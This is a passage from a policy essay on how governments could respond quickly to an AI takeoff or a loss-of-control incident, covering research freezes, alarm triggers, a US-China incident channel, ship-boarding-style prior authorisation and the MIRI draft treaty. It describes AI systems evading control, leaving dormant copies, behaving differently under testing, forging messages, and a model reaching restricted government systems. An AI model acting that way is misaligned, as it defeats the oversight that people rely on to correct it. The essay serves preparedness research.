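The agreement has to limit both how soon the freeze starts and how long it lasts, say 24 hours and 14 days. The freeze would end once inspectors confirmed that they understand how the agents made the model, that no copies are running elsewhere and that the company could stop the work again. The drafters also have to decide what happens if inspectors can't confirm this by day 14, and both options have drawbacks. If the freeze lapses unless every government agrees to renew it, one government can end it alone, which is the weakness of the thirty-day emergency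 limits in the MIRI draft. Continuing the freeze until every government is satisfied would let one hostile government keep a rival's industry closed.

A response that starts within a day would be quick enough if the takeoff lasted months, but if it lasted six days, the officer's twelve hours alone would take up a twelfth of it.

### Drafts that wait for a crisis

Few governments are ready to sign anything like this. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that this may change only after an AI crisis. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty, and China won't give outsiders access to its companies' models. The paper recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements now, so that negotiators don't have to start from nothing when a crisis changes governments' minds.

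It sets three requirements for such a draft. States must already have agreed on its core, including the main obligations, the technical and political language, the means of implementation and, in general terms, how to handle violations. The rest should come in modules that negotiators can match to the crisis, with a procedure for later amendments. Existing bodies should be ready to monitor or enforce the agreement, alone or alongside new ones.

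The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate. A US-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments wanted it, and informal talks alongside the official ones had let countries try out positions without committing themselves. Kigali is good evidence that a draft can remain usable after a deadlock, but weaker evidence about emergencies, because no sudden crisis forced the decision and the amendment came into force only in January 2019, more than two years after its adoption.

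The aftermath of Chernobyl is a better test of speed. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it publicly two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, on 26 September, the IAEA's General Conference adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and the other sets out how states request and give help.

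Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success partly to the IAEA, which gave governments somewhere to negotiate. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984, and on reportable events and the exchange of information in 1985. The crisis made governments willing to turn this guidance into law. In July 1986, government experts took up drafts that drew heavily on both sets of guidelines, and they finished in about four weeks.

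Two of the notification convention's legal details would be worth copying. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it did on 27 October, a month after its adoption. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, needs 44 named states and has still not entered into force. The notification convention also let states declare that they would apply it provisionally before it bound them.

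But the guidelines on reportable events already existed when the explosion happened, and they did not make the Soviet government warn anyone. Five months is also very fast for diplomacy but too slow for most takeoffs lasting months. The 1986 conventions prepared governments for the next nuclear accident. If the first serious AI crisis is the start of a takeoff, governments may not have a comparable period in which to sign even a well-drafted treaty.

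### What finance and WannaCry add

During the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries acted quickly because they already had the powers and staff to do so. The Financial Stability Forum became the stronger Financial Stability Board, and regulators later wrote standing rules for the largest banks. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response worked because all the major economies were suffering at once, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed and a few officials had the authority to act. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet the first two conditions, because one country might believe it was winning and the cause might be obscure.

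WannaCry spread much faster. In May 2017, this malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded ransom payments. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Some hospital trusts switched off their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. That evening, a security researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Diplomats could not have done anything useful in those hours, but a prepared instruction to hospitals might have helped. Britain later reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the incident led to little international governance because, according to the paper, no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

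Both cases suggest that national bodies will have to handle most of the response to a fast event. The Chatham House paper therefore recommends domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically when a stated trigger is met. Officials could demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and call on their foreign contacts, with courts and public scrutiny to limit abuse. Governments could pass matching laws without a treaty.

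To make drafting easier, the Chatham House plan would let governments leave the difficult questions about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until the agreement comes up for approval. This is the plan's weakest part, because those questions include who decides and what that person may order. These are central to the playbook, and governments would still be arguing about them during the crisis. The paper also acknowledges that even a finished draft, or a binding commitment, will depend on political will when the time comes.

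### A pause that starts at a threshold

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, a research nonprofit, William MacAskill proposed that governments agree in advance on when a pause would start and work out most of the politics during it. They would define a threshold that marks the beginning of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once the threshold was crossed.

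During that month the United States would host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or do anything similarly aggressive. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, much as it wrote most of the UN Charter. The agenda would be enormous, including limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, the protection of democracy once armies no longer need people, and the rights of digital beings.

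The threshold has to fall within a fairly narrow window. If it comes too early, politicians won't believe that an explosion is near, and AI systems will be less useful as advisers to the negotiators. If it comes too late, there may already be a serious risk of an AI takeover. The leading country may also already be too powerful to worry about what others could do, such as refusing to supply essential equipment.

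MacAskill thinks the United States might accept a month-long pause because it would lose little if its lead is longer than that, and because a pause would make theft or a pre-emptive attack less likely. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, which would be a long enough lead. But a lead of months is worth less if a rival's AI is also speeding up, and MacAskill admits that the United States might lose too much by pausing if its lead is only a few months.

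He also concedes that the plan suits a "medium-speed" takeoff, which gathers pace over several months or a few years. In a takeoff lasting days or weeks, which he considers very unlikely, the explosion would be well under way by the time the delegates arrived. He replies that if governments had made the agreement in advance, the pause could begin as soon as AI crossed the threshold.

That would remove the delay in convening delegates, but the panel would still need time to decide. A panel that took as long as METR did over Anthropic's July models would decide too late. It would be better if the benchmarks automatically triggered a short pause, which the panel would confirm or cancel within a few days.

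MacAskill's convention might not finish its work within the month-long pause. In 1986, the experts needed about four weeks for two narrow treaties on which the IAEA had already done years of work. His convention would have the same time for a dozen subjects, and states would still have to ratify the results. He expects that planning a convention would encourage people to do much of the drafting beforehand, as they often do with national constitutions, and that delegates could extend the pause. Both his proposal and Chatham House's are therefore needed, because Chatham House's would provide finished drafts and his would give governments time to sign them.

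### What exists for loss of control

Stopping AI systems after a loss of control is much harder than freezing research at a cooperative company. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response. Governments and companies had not agreed on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to look for. They relied mostly on developers' own tests, with little independent checking, although a model may behave differently when people test it. RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, along with written escalation procedures and regular exercises.

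Nine months later, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, reported a similar gap between countries. No operational criteria existed for deciding when an incident was too serious for one country to handle alone. They proposed criteria, triggers and thresholds that governments could share while still choosing their own responses. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado point out that a trigger won't work, however it is worded, if the people who are supposed to detect an event can't see the relevant information.

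Researchers have worked out the action in the most detail. The framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) separates accidents from adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. An accident might involve many agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can supervise them. Disconnecting the agents from each other should end it, so automatic circuit-breakers are suitable. An adversarial system adapts to each measure, so authorised people have to choose when to escalate. The framework matches the measures to three classes of severity.

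| Severity | Adversarial system | Accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes (closed test environments), human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks, denying it computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on compute |
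| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at the price of catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher says people must eliminate the threat before relaxing any measure, because an adversarial system may have left dormant copies on other devices. A fixed limit of 15 minutes or 14 days would therefore be dangerous here, though it suits a trading halt or a research freeze. The framework also recommends preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies for a shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order one if they think society can cope.

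The framework leaves out nearly everything that states would have to negotiate, including detection, verification and geopolitics. It does include a warning that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Governments could adopt much of the table as it stands, but they would still have to write the triggers and decide who gives the orders. Getting permission to act against another state's project would be even harder.

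### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made one relevant agreement, to set up what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House announced the channel on 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed it the next day in almost the same words. The two governments also created a regular dialogue on AI, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they had scheduled its next exchange for November.

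Before travelling to China that month, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct channel for serious incidents and an exchange of testing methods, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). More than seven weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had published who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had a working hotline ten weeks after signing the agreement to set it up.

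The channel offers little as a playbook, because it lets governments report that a trigger has occurred, but they have published no triggers and promised no action. An incident mentioned in the same EconoTimes article shows the difficulty. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the US government would have had to decide whether to call the Chinese government, which would then have had to judge whether it was really an accident. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

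Existing hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says that the defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be too slow in a takeoff lasting days. Chinese officials did not answer hotline calls after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, similar to the talks that the two militaries hold on safety at sea. Officials who meet regularly are more likely to answer a hotline call. The 1986 notification convention is another useful model because it requires each state to name a contact point available around the clock.

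Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Two days before the meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI exchange, and it is unclear whether officials held the exchange.

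### Alarms that come too early or too late

Even a well-drafted trigger will sometimes go off for no reason. Takeoffs are rare, so most alarms from a fairly good trigger would be false. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a takeoff starts in any given month. Suppose also that the trigger fires in 90% of the months when one starts and in 5% of the months when none does. The chance that an alarm is real is then

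(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Governments would face a false alarm about every twenty months. If each false alarm closed the frontier AI industry for a month, they would probably abandon the playbook before they needed it. Requiring a second, independent check of the same quality to confirm the first would raise the chance that an alarm was real to about 77%, but the system would then catch only 81% of takeoffs. The checks would rarely be independent, because both would probably use the same company's data.

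The first response to an alarm should do little harm if the alarm is false. An alarm could freeze AI-run research for two days while inspectors investigate, and a longer pause would start only if they confirmed the alarm. This would also partly answer a reader of the Forethought note who worried that a benchmark might signal an explosion when progress was not exploding. The reader's other worry, that governments waiting for a single dramatic threshold might neglect dangers that build up gradually, is harder to answer.

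People also change their behaviour when they know where a trigger is set. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on the day it took effect, and again three days later within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had sold faster as prices approached the limit, for fear of being unable to sell once the market closed. AI developers close to a threshold that triggers a pause would have a similar reason to hurry, perhaps by finishing a training run before the pause began.

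A late alarm is worse than a false one. Companies may hide results, and a model may behave well in tests, so it would help to have several triggers, such as a company's report, an inspector's finding and a whistleblower's warning, any of which could start the two-day freeze. With three independent triggers as good as the one above, governments would miss only one takeoff in a thousand, but they would have a false alarm about every seven months. That may be tolerable if the freeze lasts two days, but certainly not if it lasts a month.

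### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999) for plans that organisations write for disasters they know little about. Such plans persuade the public that experts have the danger under control, whether or not the plans would work. One of Clarke's cases is the plan for a large oil spill in Alaska, which promised equipment at the scene within five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, the response barge was out of service, with its equipment unloaded, and took more than twelve hours to arrive. A plan for losing control of an AI system could also be a fantasy document, because nobody has ever had to shut down computing across several countries to stop one.

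In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second of 195 countries in readiness for epidemics. New Zealand ranked 35th but had a far lower death rate from COVID-19 than either. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates, whereas greater trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. The World Health Organization raised the alarm in January 2020, but governments then improvised very different responses, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe.

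A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* weakens that result. It corrected for unreported deaths and differences in age, and found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality. Some of its authors worked for an organisation that helps to produce the index, so the question is not settled. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Controlling an epidemic takes the cooperation of millions of people, which is probably why trust mattered so much. A research freeze needs only a few companies and data centres to carry out a few instructions, but the COVID-19 evidence counts more heavily against the severe measures in Gruetzemacher's framework, such as cutting off electricity, because the public would have to tolerate them.

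Exercises are the usual answer to Clarke, and RAND and Chatham House both recommend them. A plan that nobody has practised may depend on equipment that isn't there, and an exercise is a fairly cheap way to find out. There is some encouraging evidence from Boston, where hospitals and emergency services had practised for mass-casualty attacks before the 2013 marathon bombing. Every injured person who reached a hospital alive survived. The city also had several trauma centres close to the finish line, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

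But governments may not fix the faults that an exercise reveals. In October 2016 the British government simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. Officials had still not carried out many of the resulting recommendations when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later. An AI exercise would have to involve the companies and measure how long they took to stop a real computing cluster, and a second exercise would have to check whether that time had fallen. Washington and Beijing could begin with a much simpler test. Operators on the line between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, and an unannounced night-time test of the new AI channel would at least show whether anybody answers.

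## Can an international body authorise fast national action in advance?

A playbook requires several governments to act together in an emergency, whereas prior authorisation lets one government, or a few, act without the others. An international body could give such action legitimacy, meaning acceptance by other states, but its permission would not provide new means of acting. The United States could already cut the power to a data centre in Virginia, and its armed forces could probably destroy one in most other countries.

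### What legitimacy adds to power

America's two wars against Iraq roughly show how much that acceptance matters. In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised force to free Kuwait. More than thirty countries joined the American-led coalition, and other governments paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion the war cost the United States. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without a new authorisation. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and the United States paid nearly all of its own costs. The comparison overstates the effect of the Council's vote, because in 1990 Iraq had just invaded a neighbour and many governments would have opposed Iraq anyway.

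*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, describes what happens when powerful states reject an institution's right to authorise intervention. These states withhold help, such as permission to cross their airspace, and press their allies to do the same. They may feel threatened and form new alliances. The quarrel can also damage cooperation on unrelated matters such as trade.

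A government trying to stop a dangerous training run abroad would need a lot of help, perhaps including a foreign cloud company's records or a promise from chipmakers not to replace the hardware it had disabled. It would also have to avoid starting a war. Suppose American operators break into a data centre in Malaysia, where a Chinese company rents the chips, to stop AI agents that have escaped human control. The company's security staff would see an American intrusion, and Chinese officials might have only hours to decide what it meant. If both governments had already accepted this kind of intrusion and agreed on a message to accompany it, those officials would at least have an innocent explanation to check.

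The explanation has to reach the people who monitor for attacks. Norway told Russia weeks ahead that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

### Standards for a grant of authority

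Some authorisations from international bodies don't deserve to be accepted. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose standards for judging such bodies, and most of them suit a grant of emergency powers. Democratic states should give the body their continuing consent. The body must not persistently violate basic human rights. It should provide benefits that states could not get without it, and its conduct should roughly match its own rules and goals. Outsiders also need enough information to check whether it meets these standards and to argue for changes.

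Applied to AI, the human rights standard counts against very broad permissions. A permission to use "all necessary means" against a runaway system would be hard to defend, because Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down power and production, which could kill many people. The standard on benefits counts against a committee that must vote again before each use, because that arrangement would save little time. A body that acted against a data centre in Kazakhstan but overlooked the same violation in California would fail the standard on conduct.

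Openness is more awkward, because the evidence would often come from spies or company secrets. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into a standard, information about whether the actor met it, and a penalty for failing to. A government could keep its sources secret during the emergency and show them to independent reviewers afterwards. *The Preventive Use of Force*, an earlier proposal by Buchanan and Keohane, attached penalties to such a review. They could fall on the states that had intervened or on those that had opposed the intervention, depending on what the reviewers found. Under such a scheme, a government that blocked a justified shutdown would also risk a penalty.

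The consent standard fits AI least well. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government which systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on by consenting. That may be right as moral philosophy, but a permission that China rejects will not prevent Chinese retaliation. They recognise this problem in their 2011 paper, where they reject a coalition of democracies as an alternative to the Security Council, partly because China and Russia would probably see it as an alliance against them. China's acceptance matters for AI whatever one thinks of its government, because it has data centres, engineers and the means to retaliate.

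Consent can also be less free than it looks. Buchanan and Keohane observe that weak states join the World Trade Organization because staying out would cost them so much. The same doubt applies to the best working example of prior authorisation, in which small states with large shipping registers gave permission to the United States.

### Ship boarding, where silence means yes

On the high seas, a navy normally needs permission from a ship's flag state before boarding it. This is a problem if the ship is carrying missile parts and the flag state's officials can't be reached quickly. In May 2003, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a loose group of states that cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The United States then began seeking permission from the main flag states.

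Liberia signed first, on 11 February 2004. It had the world's second-largest shipping register, and the Taipei Times (2004) reported that the agreement covered more than 2,000 ships. The United States must still ask Liberia for permission for each ship, but according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, it may treat two hours without a reply as consent. Panama accepted the same two-hour rule in May, and the Marshall Islands accepted a four-hour limit in August.

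Panama and the United States took thirteen years to get from their first arrangement to a two-hour answer about a suspected weapons shipment. In 1991 they agreed to police Panama's waters jointly against drug smuggling, illegal fishing and contraband. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Panama Supplementary Arrangement on U.S. Coast Guard Assistance* (2002) contains the two-hour rule, but only for smuggling. The amendment in the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004) extended the arrangement to weapons of mass destruction, and the two governments applied it from the day they signed.

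Liberia signed its ship boarding agreement less than nine months after the PSI began. That would have been much harder without a model to copy, and the U.S. Department of State's *Ship Boarding Agreements* confirms that the drafters based the whole series on arrangements against drug trafficking. New permissions still take time to negotiate. allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement* reports that Liberia and the United States signed another maritime agreement in May 2026, covering illegal fishing, drugs and piracy, after negotiations that began in 2024.

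A flag state's silence gives only narrow permission. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004), American officers who get no answer from the Marshall Islands may board the ship, inspect its documents, question the people on it and search for weapons. If they find any, they need further authorisation to detain the ship, and the Marshall Islands keeps the first right to prosecute. The Marshall Islands can also refuse the boarding or search the ship itself, if it answers in time.

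Other details make the permission easier to accept. The officers must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and may use only necessary force. Owners can claim compensation for an unjustified search. Under the Panamanian arrangement, an American vessel must fly Panama's flag alongside its own during an operation, which shows whose authority it is using. Requests go to named maritime officials who can decide without calling a cabinet meeting, and the Marshall Islands agreement requires contact points that can respond at any hour.

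Panama's two hours start when it receives the request, while the Marshall Islands' four hours start only when its officials acknowledge the request. The Marshall Islands agreement requires them to do so immediately, but if they never did, the four hours would never start. An AI agreement should follow Panama and count from delivery.

It is unclear how many shipments the PSI has stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) records early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness would be difficult to measure. In a well-known 2011 case, an American destroyer intercepted the *Light*, a Belize-flagged ship that the United States suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. Belize, which had signed a similar agreement, gave the Americans permission to board. The North Korean captain refused, and the Americans followed the ship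 until it turned back rather than board by force. Belize's permission probably made the pressure on the ship more credible, but the pressure still required a navy ship at the scene.

The agreements also don't cover the ships that matter most, since North Korea hasn't signed one and won't. An AI version would have the same gap. Countries that host foreign companies' data centres might well accept inspections in exchange for chips, as small flag states did for good relations with Washington, but China is much less likely to accept them on its own territory.

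### Why the African Union has not used Article 4(h)

Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Every member accepted this by joining, so the Union does not need the target state's consent at the time of an intervention. The Union has never invoked the article.

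The African Union came closest to invoking Article 4(h) in Burundi. In December 2015, after months of political killings, the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. If the government refused, the council would recommend that the Assembly of heads of state invoke the article. President Pierre Nkurunziza threatened to fight the troops. At the end of January 2016, the Assembly decided to send a delegation for talks instead.

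One reason is that the article only gives the Assembly a right to decide later whether to act, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Presidents must make that decision, and some of them could imagine being the next target. They would also have had to find soldiers and money for an invasion that Burundi's army had promised to resist.

Neighbouring states acted much faster in the Gambia a year later. President Yahya Jammeh had lost an election and refused to leave. In January 2017 a West African force led by Senegal crossed the border at the invitation of the winner, Adama Barrow, and Jammeh flew into exile within days. The Gambia is tiny and Senegal surrounds it on land, so intervening there was far easier than it would have been in Burundi. Still, a willing neighbour with an invitation from a recognised president achieved more than a continent-wide right to intervene that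 nobody was assigned to use.

The boarding agreements avoid the Assembly's problem because they name who may act and delay favours that party, whereas delay under Article 4(h) protects the target.

Buchanan and Keohane's 2011 proposal lies between the two. An elected government would sign a contract naming the states that could intervene if somebody overthrew it by force. The contract would cover a military coup, for instance, but not "creeping authoritarianism", because people would disagree about whether that had happened. A legitimate government could cancel the contract at any time, but the leaders of a coup could not. Buchanan and Keohane admit that the named states might break their promise, though clear criteria would at least make it more embarrassing to do so.

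### What governments could authorise for AI

A government can shut down a data centre on its own soil without foreign permission, but it needs a domestic law, officials who can reach the operator at night, and a way to check that the machines are off. Other states could make the decision easier by agreeing in advance not to claim damages if the shutdown disrupts services their citizens use, and to keep their own developers from using the interruption to get ahead.

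The United States showed in June 2026 how fast a government can act alone. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

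No treaty body could have acted that quickly, and none needed to, because the company was American. The case is good evidence that national powers can reach a leading developer quickly, but weak evidence that they could stop a takeoff. Taking a model away from customers does not by itself prevent its developer from using it for research, which is where an intelligence explosion would happen. Other governments also had no agreed trigger by which to judge the order, and no commitment to hold back their own companies. They could have taken the order for a safety measure, a trade measure or a domestic quarrel. During a takeoff lasting weeks, a rival that misread such an order might speed up its own development.

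Cutting off cloud access affects other countries more directly, because companies often rent chips located abroad. An agreement could let the country with the chips suspend a customer for 72 hours after a stated trigger, with compensation if the alarm proved false. The customer's government would know in advance that the suspension would end and what evidence it would see, so it would be less likely to mistake the suspension for an embargo.

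Inspection is the closest match to boarding a ship. Suppose inspectors suspect that a site with 100,000 H100 chips, in a country other than the United States or China, is running a forbidden training job. The host government has four hours to answer a request for entry. If it doesn't reply, inspectors may enter, read the logs and halt training on the chips for two days. They may not seize the chips or copy the models, just as officers who board a ship because its flag state didn't reply may not keep the ship.

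A violator could make use of even a few hours. At the chip speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a site of that size could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in four hours, more than the draft would allow for an entire training run. In 24 hours it could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴. The operator should therefore have to pause the suspect job when the request arrives and keep the chips idle until the answer comes. The inspectors would also need to be nearby, because a team that had to cross an ocean would lose most of the time saved by the four-hour rule.

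A state might also invite help against its own AI systems. A small country that hosts large data centres could authorise named partners to disconnect them if its government lost control of the systems inside. This would be a version of Buchanan and Keohane's contract, with a loss of control in place of the coup. The difficulty over cancellation would be worse, because an AI system with access to a ministry's communications might forge a message withdrawing the permission, or answer "no" within the four hours. Diplomats may not recognise the forgery, though they can usually recognise a general who has seized power. The partners would need a way to confirm a refusal without using the affected network, such as having an official speak in person at an embassy.

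### Protective action in the MIRI draft

Action against a violator abroad is the most dangerous thing to authorise, and MIRI's draft treaty authorises it. The clause is in Article XII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lets any party take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and they may be directed at states that never joined the treaty or have left it.

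The treaty requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Unless time is short, the acting state must first try other steps, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. At the start of the operation, or as soon as security allows, it must publish a statement that identifies the target and explains what would end the operation. The treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If the Council finds the action unjustified, it can call for sanctions against the state or require it to give up AI hardware.

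In return, the other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it. This promise is the main thing the clause adds. A state that was sure it faced extinction would act with or without a treaty, but its action would be less likely to start a wider war if the target had already accepted the rules.

Taken literally, the promise also covers a Chinese cyberattack on a data centre in California. To keep it, an American president would have to believe that China had good evidence, that the damage was proportionate and that nothing worse was coming, and then explain to voters why the country was not retaliating. It is difficult to imagine any president doing so because of a treaty alone. The clause would be more believable if the target were a small violator and Washington and Beijing had both examined the evidence first. A state that never joined has made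 no promise, so when the target is such a state, the clause can reassure only other states.

The trigger is also uneven. The draft doesn't define "credible evidence", and each party decides for itself whether it has any. Because intentions are hard to prove, the drafters presume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. This gives inspectors something they can measure. But the limit is 10²⁴ operations, which many ordinary models had passed by 2025, so a company that trained a mediocre chatbot without permission would meet one of the conditions for an attack. Only the requirements of necessity and proportionality could then prevent one. A better clause would let a party act on its own only to interrupt a training run, and would require a vote before anybody destroyed hardware.

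The voting rules in this version would make such a requirement workable. Its Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and no member has a veto. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection. When the Director-General proposes an urgent change to the treaty's limits, the Council has 24 hours to seek consensus before it votes. The later version relies instead on consensus, at first between only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership by arguing that fewer parties can change the agreement more quickly, but this is true only if the two countries agree.

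In the fifteen-member version, a developer has approval to train a model in the monitored range if the agency does not reply to its request within 30 days, although the agency can ask for more time as often as it likes. The later version requires written approval before any such run starts. This is safer during a takeoff, when an overloaded agency might miss many deadlines.

### How a permission outlives its purpose

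Security Council Resolution 678, the authorisation that helped the United States in 1991, caused trouble in 2003. It allowed states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. Force could begin after 15 January 1991, but the resolution set no date for the permission to end. In April 1991 the Council set ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction.

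The American and British governments built their legal case for the 2003 invasion on these texts. In November 2002 the Council had found, in Resolution 1441, that Iraq was in material breach of its duty to disarm. The two governments argued that this breach ended the ceasefire and so revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force. France, Russia and China had said when they voted for Resolution 1441 that it did not authorise force automatically, and most international lawyers rejected the revival argument. Kuwait had been free for twelve years by then, and the two governments now meant to remove the Iraqi government, which the coalition of 1991 had chosen not to do.

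The veto made Resolution 678's authorisation of force hard to withdraw. Any permanent member can stop the Council from authorising force, and can also stop it from ending an authorisation that has no expiry date, which lawyers sometimes call the reverse veto. The United States or Britain could have vetoed any attempt to cancel the resolution.

A permission to act against dangerous AI could be stretched in the same way. Suppose governments authorise cyberattacks on data centres that are training a model able to start a takeoff. Five years later, one of them uses the permission against a rival's military AI, or against a company that is merely ahead of its own companies. That government could argue in good faith, and perhaps correctly, that efficiency gains had made smaller training runs dangerous.

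Expiry dates are the obvious protection, but if renewal had to be unanimous, one government could block it and make the permission lapse just before it was needed. It would be better to limit the length of each use and keep the general permission in force until a majority cancelled it. A state could interrupt a training run for 72 hours, say, and would then need a vote to extend the interruption. Buchanan and Keohane suggest something similar for their contracts, which would not need the Security Council's approval but which the Council could void with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto. No permanent member could therefore use its veto to block a contract or to keep a bad one in force.

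Some governments won't wait for permission under any rules. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor without asking anyone. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with the United States voting in favour, but Israel faced few further consequences. Even the boarding agreements partly formalised existing practice. The Taipei Times cited a shipping journalist's view that the US Navy had been boarding ships anyway and could now do so legally.

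This weakens the case for prior authorisation, but less than it might seem. An agreement can still change how a determined government acts, by giving it a reason to warn the target, limit the damage and submit to a review. It may also persuade a hesitant government to act. But it cannot make other states believe the evidence. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council intelligence on Iraq's weapons, including recordings and satellite photographs. Most members were not persuaded, and the weapons turned out not to exist. A government that announced that a rival's AI was about to escape control would have a harder case to make, and perhaps only a few hours to persuade other states.

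## Can slow institutions give governments a shared picture of the danger in time?

When Colin Powell addressed the Security Council in February 2003, its members could also draw on reports from UN weapons inspectors, who had returned to Iraq the previous November. Nine days after Powell's speech, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that they had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a few empty chemical munitions. The inspectors did not prevent the war, but their account proved far more accurate than Powell's, and hesitant governments could use it without having to trust Washington. No international body has inspectors who can enter AI companies and give governments a similar independent account.

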